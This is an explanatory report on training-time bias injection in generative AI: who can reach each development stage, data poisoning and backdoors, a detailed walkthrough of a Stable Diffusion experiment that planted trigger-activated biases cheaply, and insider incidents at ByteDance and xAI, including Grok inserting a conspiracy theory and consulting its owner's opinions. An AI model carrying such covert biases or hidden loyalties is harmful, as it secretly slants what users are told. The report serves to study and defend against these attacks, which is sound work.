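# Who could bias a generative AI model during training, and what access each would need

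## How a model is trained and who can reach each stage

A generative AI model, such as a chatbot or image generator, is a computer program that produces new text, images, sound or video in response to a request. Programmers train the model on a very large number of examples instead of writing rules for its answers. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model can reproduce patterns in the examples. If the examples favour a certain view, the model's answers tend to favour it too.

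Training-time bias injection means deliberately changing a model's data, training or weights so that its outputs favour a chosen view, group, person or product. Someone who can choose the training examples, add to them or change the weights can do this. What they need, such as a web page or a password to the training cluster, depends on the stage of development at which they intervene.

### The stages, from web data to product

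The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides development into six stages, from collecting data to updating a product after release. Different developers sometimes carry out different stages.

Developers first gather text and images from across the internet with crawlers, programs that visit public pages at intervals and copy them. They then remove duplicates and filter out harmful material. According to *Generative AI Models* (2024), a survey of risks for industry and public authorities, some of what the crawlers collect enters the training data without thorough integrity checks. Anyone who can publish a web page can therefore put text where a crawler may copy it. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) describes two other routes, contributing to crowdsourced collections and releasing a tainted dataset for free use.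 Employees who write the developer's filters decide what stays in the data. Developers also use other AI models to prepare their data, and an attacker may manipulate those models too.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, and uses data mostly from the web. It takes weeks or months and yields a base model, which has broad knowledge but little polish. Few developers publish the details, but the Allen Institute for AI and its university partners released the data, code and intermediate versions for their Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Two shorter phases followed: mid-training, on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then training on 50 to 100 billion tokens to teach the models to handle long documents. These three phases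 took about 47 days for the version with 32 billion weights, mostly on 1,024 specialised chips. Leading commercial developers use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for the same stage.

An outsider can reach pre-training only through the data. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on secret tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider this route relatively easy because it needs no access to the company. They also consider it hard to steer, because the outsider cannot control whether the text survives the filters, gets selected for training by the developer, or has the intended effect. Engineers who run the training face fewer of these obstacles and may be able to change the mix of data, the training code or the saved weights. Banerjee and Aarne also worry that someone could swap the legitimate weights for a poisoned set trained elsewhere.

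Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on selected examples of good answers. They also collect human ratings of its answers and reward it for producing the kind that people prefer. This stage is shorter than pre-training, and took about nine days for Olmo 3, including repeated runs to find good settings. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that post-training data are also often orders of magnitude smaller than pre-training data. A few hundred added samples therefore make up a far larger share of the post-training data than of a web crawl, and they bear directly on how the model answers people.

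Most post-training data come from private sources, and Banerjee and Aarne conclude that an attacker generally needs insider access to poison them. But people outside the developer's own staff can also have this access. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) points out that developers often buy example answers from outside vendors, and considers an adversary who controls some of the contractors and can add samples but cannot alter the training process. Developers also increasingly use synthetic data, which is text written by another model, so the supplier of that text could introduce bias too. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, found that harmless-looking stories and code from a biased model could pass a chosen social bias to a model trained on them.

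Before release, the developer builds the model into a product. *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, from the system around it, such as ChatGPT, which adds a chat window, content processing and web access. Some providers, the companies that train a model or serve it to others, keep the weights private and let customers send requests through an API, an interface between programs. These providers can retrain or replace the model, and their customers cannot inspect the weights. Other developers publish the weights. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, fine-tune it and upload the altered copy, which another company may build on.

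Training often continues after release, as developers use feedback to improve the model, and this gives ordinary users a small amount of influence. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a group of users could prompt a model to give slanted answers and then reward them with "thumbs up" ratings. This is an exception to their rule that post-training poisoning requires an insider. In an early case in 2016, users changed Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company had put on Twitter and updated in real time from its conversations. Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), counts the Tay case as the first real-world poisoning attack.

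### Five terms and one invented example

Suppose a bicycle maker, Veldra, wants a chatbot to recommend its bicycles. Veldra's marketing manager has no contact with the chatbot's developer, but knows a contractor who writes example answers for the developer. The contractor slips 300 dialogues into a batch. In each, a user asks about cycling to work in the rain, and the answer praises a Veldra.

The contractor has carried out *data poisoning*, which means placing chosen samples in training data so that the model learns what the adversary wants. NIST distinguishes this from model poisoning, which the contractor could not carry out because it requires direct control of the model and its weights.

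After training, the chatbot recommends Veldra when a question mentions both cycling and rain, and behaves normally otherwise. This planted behaviour is a *backdoor*. The word, combination of words or topic that activates a backdoor is its *trigger*, which here is the combination of cycling and rain. Some backdoors have a random string of characters as their trigger, so that only someone who knows the string can activate them. A person who wants to influence the public needs a trigger that ordinary users will type without knowing that it is a trigger. Poisoning can also produce a bias with no trigger. The chatbot would then praise Veldra in every conversation about bicycles, and testers could find the bias by asking about bicycles several times.

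Testers now put 1,000 questions about cycling in the rain to the chatbot, and 620 answers recommend Veldra. The *bias rate*, the share of outputs that show the chosen bias, is 62%. To see how much the contractor's dialogues contributed, the testers need to put the same questions to a version of the model trained without them. If 40 of that version's answers recommend Veldra, the rate has risen from 4% to 62%. *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2024) uses the bias rate to measure unintended bias in a clean model and the success of the attack in an attacked model.

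A *threat model* describes who the adversary is, what they want, what they know and what they can reach. In the example, the adversary is a marketing manager who has a contractor's help and wants sales without anyone noticing. The manager knows that the developer trains on the contractor's dialogues, but not how it filters them, and can reach one batch of data. If the contractor were instead an engineer with permission to edit the weights, the aim could be the same, but the threat model and the defences worth using would differ. For example, checking every dialogue that arrives from outside would not stop the engineer.

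### Injected, accidental and disclosed bias

The untouched chatbot already recommended Veldra in 4% of its answers without being asked to. All models have such leanings, and NIST says in a separate publication on AI bias that no one can reduce the risk to zero.

Accidental bias has several sources. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes Amazon's hiring tool, which learned to treat the word "women's" in an application as a sign of rejection because Amazon had trained it on accurate records of a history of hiring men. Another source is data that cover some people poorly. Buolamwini and Gebru found in 2018 that commercial face classifiers made errors on up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, because developers had built the training sets from the faces that were easiest to find. These systems were not generative, but generative models also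 learn from records and convenient samples.

Cleaner data would not remove all bias. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) cites studies in which models exaggerated the biases in their data, and others in which they showed new ones, such as a preference for text written by AI over text written by people. Fine-tuning on neutral material also shifts a model's preferences slightly. In experiments on planted preferences, *From Data to Behavior* (2026) found these shifts substantially smaller than those from deliberately biased data. The size of a shift is therefore a clue to whether it was deliberate, but only for someone who can compare the model with its earlier version.

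A developer may also deliberately train a bias into its model and disclose it. It might announce, for example, that its chatbot will not endorse election candidates or that it favours official sources on health. The developer would use the same techniques as an adversary, but a disclosed editorial policy differs from covert injection because users can learn of it, object to it or choose another product. The distinction is not always clear. Banerjee and Aarne say that human organisations already blur the line between "editorial standards" and "enforced loyalty", and that people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. A company can also hide a specific preference behind a vague published policy.

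Bias is injected rather than accidental if someone intended it, and the injection is covert rather than open policy if they concealed it. Outputs alone may not show either. The chatbot might give the same answers, word for word, whether the 62% for Veldra came from the contractor's dialogues, from a club of enthusiastic owners who filled the web with sincere reviews, or from a sponsorship deal that the developer announced on its website. To tell these apart, an investigator would need the training data, the company's records or the testimony of the people involved. Even the data may not be enough. NIST cites research showing that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature of the data without some further assumption about the attack.

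One case fits none of the three neatly. A company may discover that its model accidentally favours the company's own products, and leave the bias in place. Nobody injected the bias, but the company has begun to conceal it.

### Changes in training and changes at the time of use

A chatbot's answer depends both on its training and on material the model receives during use, which does not change its weights. Public reports often attribute any slanted answer to training.

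One such source is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product's operator places before the user's request, for example that the model is a financial assistant and should be brief. If a Veldra sympathiser at the developer adds the line "recommend Veldra bicycles", the answers can change from the next request onwards without any retraining, and deleting the line removes the instruction just as quickly. The line is not part of the weights, so a person who downloads them does not receive it. Removing a bias from the weights requires the developer to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version.

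Many products search the web while answering and pass the text of the pages they find to the model along with the question. NIST lists control over such pages as a separate capability, "resource control", distinct from control over training data. Veldra might publish a flattering comparison of rain bicycles today, and a chatbot with web search could repeat it this afternoon. If a crawler also copies the page, it may influence a model that some company trains next year, and that influence can remain after Veldra takes the page down. A product whose filters block every unfavourable answer about a company will also look biased, whatever its model's weights contain.

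Testers can sometimes separate these causes by switching off web search and sending requests without a system prompt. With an open-weight model, they can run the weights on their own machines and be sure that both are absent. With a closed product, they depend on the provider, which may add instructions that customers cannot see. *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop and deploy most advanced models, so outsiders often cannot determine what caused a biased answer.

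### Four routes to a biased model

Naseh and colleagues, whose experiment planted biases in the image generator Stable Diffusion, name four scenarios in which an adversary could get poisoned samples into a model:

1. An insider uses legitimate access to put samples into the training or fine-tuning data.
2. A company or API provider uses its control of the model to spread a bias or propaganda to the people it serves.
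3. Someone fine-tunes a model on altered data and publishes the result on an open-source platform, where others trust it and download it.
4. Someone posts poisoned samples online and waits for a developer's crawler to collect them.

They assume that the adversary can inject some samples and knows which type of model is the target, but does not need access to the training pipeline. This is a minimum level of access, and it fits a person who posts samples online, although that person may have to guess the type of model. A company that builds its own model controls the whole pipeline, and someone who publishes an altered model does the fine-tuning themselves.

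The list groups adversaries by their route into the training process, whereas some other lists group them by who they are or what they want. A government, for instance, is not one of the four entries, but it could recruit the insider, put pressure on the company or pay for the web pages. The list does not rank the routes by likelihood, and Naseh and colleagues do not estimate how often anyone has used each route.

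## The Stable Diffusion experiment

Stable Diffusion is a family of open-weight models that generate images from a text description, called a prompt. Naseh and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on a few hundred poisoned pictures to test whether an adversary could plant a bias that ordinary users would activate by accident.

One of the four, Eugene Bagdasarian (earlier spelled Bagdasaryan), had already studied a similar attack on text. In *Spinning Language Models* (2022), he and Vitaly Shmatikov trained language models to add "spin" to their output when the input contained a chosen word. For example, a news summariser could write a flattering summary of any article that named a certain politician, and summarise everything else normally.

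The Stable Diffusion study's title and some of its numbers changed before publication. The first version, *Injecting Bias in Text-To-Image Models via Composite-Trigger Backdoors* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2024), appeared in June 2024 and reported tests on more than one million generated images. The final version, *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2025), appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025 and reported tests on more than 200,000. Both versions report the same highest bias rate on varied prompts, 80.8%.

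### Biasing what the prompt leaves open

No prompt describes everything in a picture. If a user asks for a president writing a letter, the model has to fill in details such as the president's hair and tie. The attack changes how the model fills them in, but the picture still shows a president writing a letter, so the user has little reason to complain.

Many earlier attacks on image generators broke the match between prompt and image, so that a request for a dog might produce a cat. Users notice this after a few images, and a developer can filter out training images that do not fit their captions. Naseh and colleagues wanted to keep the match. They express it as a function φ(x, y), which equals 1 if image y shows what prompt x asks for and 0 otherwise. A working model produces an image with φ(x, y) = 1. The attacked model must produce an image y* that still satisfies φ(x, y*) = 1 but also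 contains a feature z* that the user never requested.

The feature can serve many purposes. The researchers' examples include a boy who wears a Nike T-shirt whenever he is eating, a bald president in a red tie, a student who looks sad while reading and a doctor with dark skin. They present the doctor as a case of racial bias, but they also say that the same method could make pictures of a profession more representative, so "bias" here means only a shift that someone chose. Their measurements show how far the pictures moved in the chosen direction, but not whether the move does any harm.

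Each trigger consists of two ordinary words, usually a noun and a verb, such as "president" and "writing". The feature should appear when a prompt contains both words, but not when it contains only one. Testers who don't know the trigger have to search through pairs of words. In the first version of their paper, Naseh and colleagues estimate that 1,000 common words give a million combinations (about half that if order does not matter), and testers would need to generate many images for each. But a pair of words appears in far fewer prompts than a single word, which limits how often the attack has any effect.

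### Building and scoring the attacked models

For each bias, the researchers made 400 poisoned samples, which were pictures with captions. They used the language model GPT-4 to write descriptions containing the trigger words and the planted feature, and Midjourney, a commercial image generator, to make pictures from them. They then removed any mention of the feature from the captions, so a picture of a bald president in a red tie had a caption that mentioned only a president writing.

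They generated the pictures because the web has too few of them. In LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, they found 1,005 images with both "president" and "writing" in the caption, but only one showed a bald president in a red tie. They found no images with "Einstein" and "writing" in the caption that showed a top hat. Before image generators became good and cheap, an adversary with such a specific aim would have had to stage or edit the pictures.

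The training set also contained 400 clean pictures whose captions had only the first trigger word, and 400 with only the second. These taught the model to connect the feature with the pair rather than with either word alone. When the researchers used fewer clean pictures, the bias appeared more often with one word alone. When they increased the number of poisoned pictures in steps from 50 to 1,600, the bias rate rose for the pair and, more slowly, for single words.

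The basic training set for one bias held about 1,200 pictures, a third of them poisoned. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 and the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) on such sets. They trained SDXL for 50 passes through its set.

To measure the result, the researchers wrote 300 test prompts for each trigger pair, split equally among short, medium and long. They generated 20 images per prompt from the attacked model and 20 from the untouched model for comparison, or 6,000 images from each. LLaVA, a vision-language model, then scored every image by answering a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether it showed a top hat.

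People checked LLaVA's answers on 500 images for the racial bias and the top hat. For the racial bias, they found the feature in 89.0% of the images and LLaVA detected it in 87.4%, and their answers matched on 97.6% of images. For the top hat, both totals were 73.4%, but the answers matched on only 90.4% of images, so LLaVA missed a top hat as often as it detected one that wasn't there. The researchers report no such check for age, gender, baldness or ties. Age seems especially open to dispute, since the question was whether a person "looks old".

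For the racial bias, LLaVA checked whether pictures showed a dark-skinned person, but the question didn't specify that this person had to be the doctor. A picture of a light-skinned doctor with a dark-skinned patient could therefore count as a success. The same error can occur with pictures from the untouched model, so comparing the two models' rates removes some of it.

### Bias rates

The table gives the bias rates for prompts that contain both trigger words. The rise is in percentage points.

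| Trigger words | Planted feature | Model | Untouched | Attacked | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor, reading | Dark-skinned doctor | Stable Diffusion 2 | 18.2% | 80.8% | 63 |
| professor, cinematic | Female professor | SDXL | 8.6% | 68.5% | 60 |
| president, writing | Bald, with a red tie | SDXL | 12.0% | 64.6% | 53 |
| Einstein, writing | Top hat | Stable Diffusion 2 | 6.9% | 47.4% | 40 |
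| president, writing | Yellow wall | Stable Diffusion 2 | 13.5% | 50.2% | 37 |
| Chinese, eating | Old person | SDXL | 44.0% | 68.8% | 25 |

The attack worked in every case, but its effect varied widely. The attacked model drew an old person in 68.8% of the pictures of Chinese people eating, almost the same as the rate for female professors. But the untouched model already did so in 44.0%, so the attack added only about 25 percentage points, compared with 60 for the professors.

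Naseh and colleagues also report an average bias rate of about 93% from a simpler test, compared with an average of about 63% for the six attacked rates in the table. In the simpler test, they generated 1,000 images from a single prompt for each bias, changing only the random starting point. The 93% is a weaker guide to what would happen in use, because users phrase their requests in many ways and add details about the place, the lighting or the style, which can weaken the trigger's effect. A single prompt that happens to suit the attack can produce the feature every time, as some did.

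Even the test with 300 prompts probably overstates the attack's success somewhat. The researchers searched two large collections of user prompts for ones containing both trigger words but found too few, so GPT-4 wrote all 300. It had also written the captions for the poisoned training pictures, so the test prompts may resemble those captions more closely than users' own prompts would.

The planted features also appeared more often when a prompt contained only one of the two trigger words. The clearest case was "professor" alone, where the share of women rose from 14.7% to 59.7%, nearly as high as with the full trigger. With "doctor" alone, the share of dark-skinned doctors rose from 16.6% to 33.9%. The researchers list this effect as a limitation of the attack but do not consider it critical in most cases.

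Apart from the planted features, the pictures changed little. The researchers used CLIPScore, a standard automatic score, to measure how well each picture matched its prompt. With both trigger words, the bald-president model scored 19.7 and the untouched SDXL scored 19.8. The difference was just as small on ordinary prompts. The researchers infer that users would be unlikely to notice the bias, particularly as it stays well below 100%, but they did not test this on users. The people who checked LLaVA's scores were looking for a feature they already knew about, which is much easier than noticing that something is odd.

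### How many extra pictures the attack would produce

A bias rate describes only the prompts that contain the trigger. The number of pictures that change also depends on how often users type it:

*extra biased images = prompts × share containing the trigger × (attacked rate − untouched rate)*

Suppose users send one million prompts to the attacked SDXL model and get one picture for each. Suppose also that 1% of the prompts contain both "president" and "writing". This share is an assumption, chosen for easy arithmetic. The result is

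1,000,000 × 0.01 × (0.646 − 0.120) = 5,260.

Of the 10,000 pictures generated with the trigger, 6,460 would show a bald president in a red tie. The untouched model would have produced 1,200 such pictures, so the attack accounts for the other 5,260.

The true share is probably far lower than 1%. In the first version of the study, Naseh and colleagues searched about seven million Midjourney prompts for pairs of trigger words. They found "president" and "writing" together in two prompts, "doctor" and "reading" in three, "Chinese" and "eating" in eight, and "professor" and "cinematic" in none. At the rate for "president" and "writing", the attack would add roughly one image of a bald president in a red tie for every seven million prompts.

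The leak would then matter far more than the full trigger. "President" on its own occurred in about 0.08% of the Midjourney prompts, or 830 in a million. For such prompts, the attacked model's bias rate was 18.6%, against 8.5% for the untouched model. That comes to about 84 extra biased pictures per million prompts, several hundred times as many as the full trigger would produce. The leak, which the researchers tried to suppress, would also be easier to find, since testers can try single words much faster than pairs.

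Midjourney's users mostly want striking pictures, and people who illustrate news stories or school materials may write "president" and "writing" more often. An adversary could also choose more common trigger words to reach more users, but testers would then be more likely to discover the attack. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) describes a later attack that makes the model add logos without a trigger, so its reach isn't limited by how rarely users type certain words.

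The researchers measured the pictures but did not show them to anyone to test whether seeing 5,260 more bald presidents would change their opinion of presidents.

### Dilution, further training and cost

Someone who runs the fine-tuning can use a training set in which one picture in three is poisoned, but someone who can only add pictures to a larger collection will have them diluted by everyone else's. To test the effect of dilution, the researchers mixed the 400 poisoned pictures and their clean companions into training sets of 10,000, 20,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 pictures, for both the racial bias and the top hat. In the largest set, 0.2% of the pictures were poisoned, and the bias rate was still well above that of the untouched model.

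This is good evidence that a large fine-tuning set does not cancel the effect of a small amount of poisoned data. It is weaker evidence about pre-training, where a model learns from hundreds of millions of pictures or more. In LAION-400M, which has 400 million pictures, 400 poisoned ones would be one in a million, a share 2,000 times smaller than the smallest tested. In the first version of their paper, Naseh and colleagues say they lacked the resources to test poisoned pre-training. They instead simulated a developer who updates an existing model with newly collected data.

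The experiment also cannot show whether the number of poisoned pictures or their share of the training set matters more at that scale. A few hundred might be enough if the number matters more, but if the share does, the adversary would need 800,000 pictures to make up 0.2% of a set like LAION-400M.

In the reverse test, the researchers trained an attacked model further on 5,000 to 50,000 clean pictures, again for the racial bias and the top hat. The bias rate fell as the number of clean pictures grew, but stayed above the untouched model's. So a company that downloads an altered model and fine-tunes it for its own purposes may weaken a planted bias without removing it.

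A likely reason is that the clean pictures were rarely related to the trigger. For large clean sets, the researchers used the Midjourney collection, in which "doctor" and "reading" occur together in about four of every ten million prompts. A random 50,000 of those pictures would have about a 2% chance of including one such prompt, so the further training hardly ever showed the model an ordinary doctor reading. A defender who knew the trigger could add many such pictures and would probably do better, but without knowing it, they would first have to find the trigger or the bias. *AutoDebias* (2026), a paper on removing biases from image generators, includes "doctor" with "reading" and "president" with "writing" among its test cases.

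The poisoned pictures cost very little to make. In the first version of the paper, Naseh and colleagues estimate that an adversary would need about 500 Midjourney requests, because roughly a fifth of the results match their captions too poorly to use. At two to three cents each, the requests would cost $10 to $15. GPT-4's descriptions would add $2.80, for a total of $12.80 to $17.80, but reusing each description for several pictures would reduce the total to around $6. In the abstract of the final version, they put the cost at $10 to $15.

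These sums cover only the 400 poisoned pictures. Generating the 800 clean ones at the same price would triple the first version's total to between $38 and $53, although existing collections can supply many of them for free. The sums also exclude the computer time and skilled labor needed for fine-tuning. An insider can use the employer's machines, and a person who posts pictures on the web leaves the training to the developer. At the final version's price, even the 800,000 pictures in the pessimistic case would cost $20,000 to $30,000, which a company or a government could afford. Getting that many pictures into the same training set unnoticed would be much harder than paying for them.

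### One experiment for four adversaries

Naseh and colleagues present their attack as suited to all four of their adversaries, but they test only what happens once the poisoned pictures are in the fine-tuning data. The results carry over less well to adversaries who have more to do outside this test. The adversary also has to know the type of model to try out the attack on it first.

The experiment best matches an adversary who publishes altered models, because the researchers did everything this adversary would do except upload the result. It is unknown whether anyone would download the altered copy and build on it.

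A company that serves its own model could do at least as much as the experiment did, since it can also retrain as often as it likes and adjust the bias after release. In the first version of the paper, Naseh and colleagues say that such a company would face minimal risk if people detected the bias. They offer no evidence for this, and it seems doubtful if the company has paying customers or answers to regulators.

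The first version describes one insider who can change the data and also train the model for several hours, and another who can only add or remove data. The main results apply to the insider who can do both. The other depends on colleagues to train the model, as in the dilution test, and to use the data as planned. The experiment didn't involve any colleagues, so nobody reviewed the new data, checked who had added them or compared the model with its previous version before release. An insider would have to get past these checks in practice.

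The experiment is least realistic for an adversary who posts pictures on the web, because the researchers put the pictures straight into the training data instead of relying on a crawler to collect them. They tested one common filter, which rejects pictures that do not match their captions. About 78% of the pictures they generated passed, and they discarded the rest before training. An outsider can run the same check, so this filter would be a weak defence on its own. But the experiment did not measure how many posted pictures a crawler would collect, which determines whether the adversary gets 400 poisoned samples into the data or four.

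Stable Diffusion's weights are public, so anyone can test an attack on it in advance. With a closed model such as Midjourney, an outsider can only test the attack on a substitute model, then wait for a new release to see whether anything has changed.

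## Insiders: incidents at ByteDance and xAI, and secret loyalties

The Stable Diffusion experiment started with the poisoned pictures already in the training data. An insider, someone with legitimate access to a developer's data, training systems or deployed product, is well placed to put them there. Martin and Mercer (2025) point out in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* that insiders also understand their employer's security and may have authority over colleagues. They consider insiders most dangerous when a capable outsider, such as a hostile state, recruits and directs them.

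Two AI companies have publicly blamed their own staff for tampering, but neither described a bias injected during training. ByteDance dismissed an intern in 2024 for sabotaging the training of a model. In 2025, xAI blamed unauthorised edits for two politically slanted changes to its chatbot, Grok. Those edits altered only the instructions that the model received at the time of use.

### Sabotage at ByteDance

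ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed the intern in August 2024. The case became widely known in October, when rumours spread on Chinese social media and the company responded with a statement. According to Futurism, ByteDance accused him of having "maliciously interfered" with model training for a research project.

The intern disrupted the model training of his own team, which Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* describes as the team behind the company's advertising technology. On this account, he abused access that came with his job. But Cybersecurity Help's *ByteDance fires intern for allegedly sabotaging internal AI model* reports that he allegedly gained unauthorised access to ByteDance's language model infrastructure. That would make him partly an intruder, but this claim fits poorly with ByteDance's statement that the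 incident did not involve its large models.

Yicai Global reported in *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* that the intern used malicious code. Rumours put the losses at tens of millions of dollars, and Rogelberg (2024) gave a figure of $10 million in the headline of *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*. ByteDance said the rumoured losses were exaggerated but published no figure of its own. Computing reported in *ByteDance fires intern for sabotage of AI project* that the company also denied he had disrupted 8,000 GPUs, the chips used for training. His motive is also uncertain. Several outlets repeated a rumour that he was angry about how the company shared out its computing resources.

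ByteDance informed industry partners and the intern's school. The public account of what he did comes mainly from the company's statement, and outsiders have little evidence to check it against.

Banerjee and Aarne would call the ByteDance case "model sabotage", which makes a model worse, as opposed to "model subversion", which makes it serve the attacker. Colleagues are also more likely to notice sabotage. Cybersecurity Help cites a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian that ByteDance's engineers had trouble finding the source of the disruption, but they knew something was wrong. If an insider successfully plants a bias, the training run finishes normally and produces a working model, so nobody has an obvious reason to investigate.

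### Two edits to Grok's instructions

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and it also answers posts on his social network, X. In February 2025, users found a new line in its system prompt with an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change and said that an employee had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out.

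Babuschkin saw the episode as proof that openness worked, since anyone could read the prompt. The Decoder, in *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), contrasted this with an instruction in the prompt never to display it. Babuschkin said that instruction was meant to keep the prompt from appearing in answers by accident.

The second edit came three months later. According to an xAI statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. For several hours, Grok replied to unrelated posts by bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) gives examples in which one user had asked about a picture of a dog and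 another about a baseball player.

Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, documented the answers first, and Gizmodo and CNBC independently confirmed them. The cause is less certain. xAI said that the edit had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had broken company policy. *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) quotes the company's admission that someone had "circumvented" its code review for prompt changes. xAI restored the earlier prompt and promised to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

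xAI did not name the person. Engadget noted in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* that the company also did not say what had happened to the staff involved. Grok generated replies saying that its prompt instructed it to accept the claim as real. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* rightly treats this as weak evidence, because language models often make up such explanations.

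Platformer, in *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, asked whether Musk or his lieutenants had been meddling with Grok for political reasons. Musk had repeatedly promoted the South African claim, so the edit matched his views. But an employee who shared those views, or wanted to please him, could also have made it. The edit led Grok to give political answers to questions about baseball, which suggests that nobody tested it properly, but that could happen with an edit by someone at any level of the company.

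Both edits took effect at the time of use, without poisoned data or retraining. They show that someone at xAI had a motive to slant Grok and that the company's internal checks were too weak to stop them, but not that an employee could get a bias past data filters and colleagues and through a long training process. However, users found the February edit by reading the prompt, and no user could read through a training set in the same way.

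The Decoder reports tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation on X, although xAI said that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggests that xAI may have fine-tuned the model or adjusted its output in another way. A routine model update or different search results could also have had this effect. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for more openness about controls other than the prompt.

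### Grok 4 and its searches for Musk's views

In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, and users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. In *Grok*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes reproducing this on his first attempt. He asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and requested a one-word answer. Its visible reasoning showed that it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering "Israel".

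Willison found no instruction to consult Musk in the system prompt or in the instructions for Grok's search tool. The prompt did include an instruction to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question. Grok also disclosed its prompt readily, which made a hidden instruction less likely. His best guess was that Grok had the information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, and that its reasoning led it to search for Musk's opinion when asked for its own.

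The behaviour varied. When another user asked the same question, Grok instead searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, Grok gave a long comparison of both sides' arguments.

xAI gave the same explanation as Willison a few days later. It added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. As The Decoder reported in *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), this fix was also a change to the prompt. It may have stopped the searches without removing the tendency that led to them.

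Of all the Grok incidents, this one points most clearly to the trained model as the source, because nothing in the known instructions called for the tendency. It still doesn't show that anyone planted the tendency deliberately. Many texts on the web connect Grok with xAI and Musk, and a model could learn that connection by accident. Checking xAI's explanation would require searching the training data for examples that taught Grok to defer to Musk, and only xAI could do that.

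### Later allegations from former staff

The later reports are about safety at xAI more broadly. In February 2026, the Greek outlet Liberal.gr, relaying TechCrunch and The Verge, reported a former employee's claim that Musk was trying to make Grok "more unhinged" because he saw safety as a form of censorship.

In June 2026, another former employee, the engineer Devin Kim, sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX. *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns* (Mullick, 2026) reports his allegation. Dmytro Sizov (2026), on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that, according to the complaint, Kim had worked on reassessing Grok's political bias. This suggests that xAI had staff examining bias after the failures of July 2025. But a complaint gives only one side, and neither report shows that anyone secretly trained a bias into Grok.

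### What engineers, data staff and executives can reach

The people who edited Grok's prompt needed access to a deployed product. An insider who wants to change the weights needs access to an earlier stage of development, and their job determines what they can do there.

Engineers who train models have the most direct access to data and weights. Banerjee and Aarne note that engineers' actions attract less attention within the company than an executive's. An engineer can make at least a small change alone. The main obstacle is other engineers, who may review the code, compare versions of the model or ask why a dataset has grown.

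Data staff choose or write the examples a model learns from. Their access is narrower, but they don't need to touch the training code, and their additions look like ordinary work. An insider among them may also be able to study the developer's filters and write samples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably check post-training data less strictly than web data, because they expect attacks from outside and underestimate the risk from their own staff.

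Not all insiders are regular employees. Martin and Mercer observe that many technology companies rely on poorly paid gig workers for fine-tuning and know little about their values. Low pay does not make these workers adversaries, and a single rater among hundreds can usually move a model very little. Still, a company may be giving some influence over its model to people it has never properly vetted.

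Executives seldom edit a dataset themselves, but they can change the rules for those who do. According to Banerjee and Aarne, senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews meant to catch misconduct. They also appoint the investigators. However, they usually need others to do the technical work, any of whom could later talk to a journalist or a court. If AI systems take over more of that work, executives will need fewer helpers.

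Banerjee and Aarne rate insider attacks as moderately likely and think the threat of prosecution partly deters them. In the United States, the law on economic espionage clearly applies when an insider works for a foreign government. For other insiders, prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. As far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested whether that act covers an employee who corrupts a model using access the employer granted.

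### Where the insider ends and the company begins

xAI called the two edits unauthorised, and that word separates an insider from the company only if someone other than the insider gives the authorisation. For most employees, this is straightforward. For the person who controls the company, it may not be.

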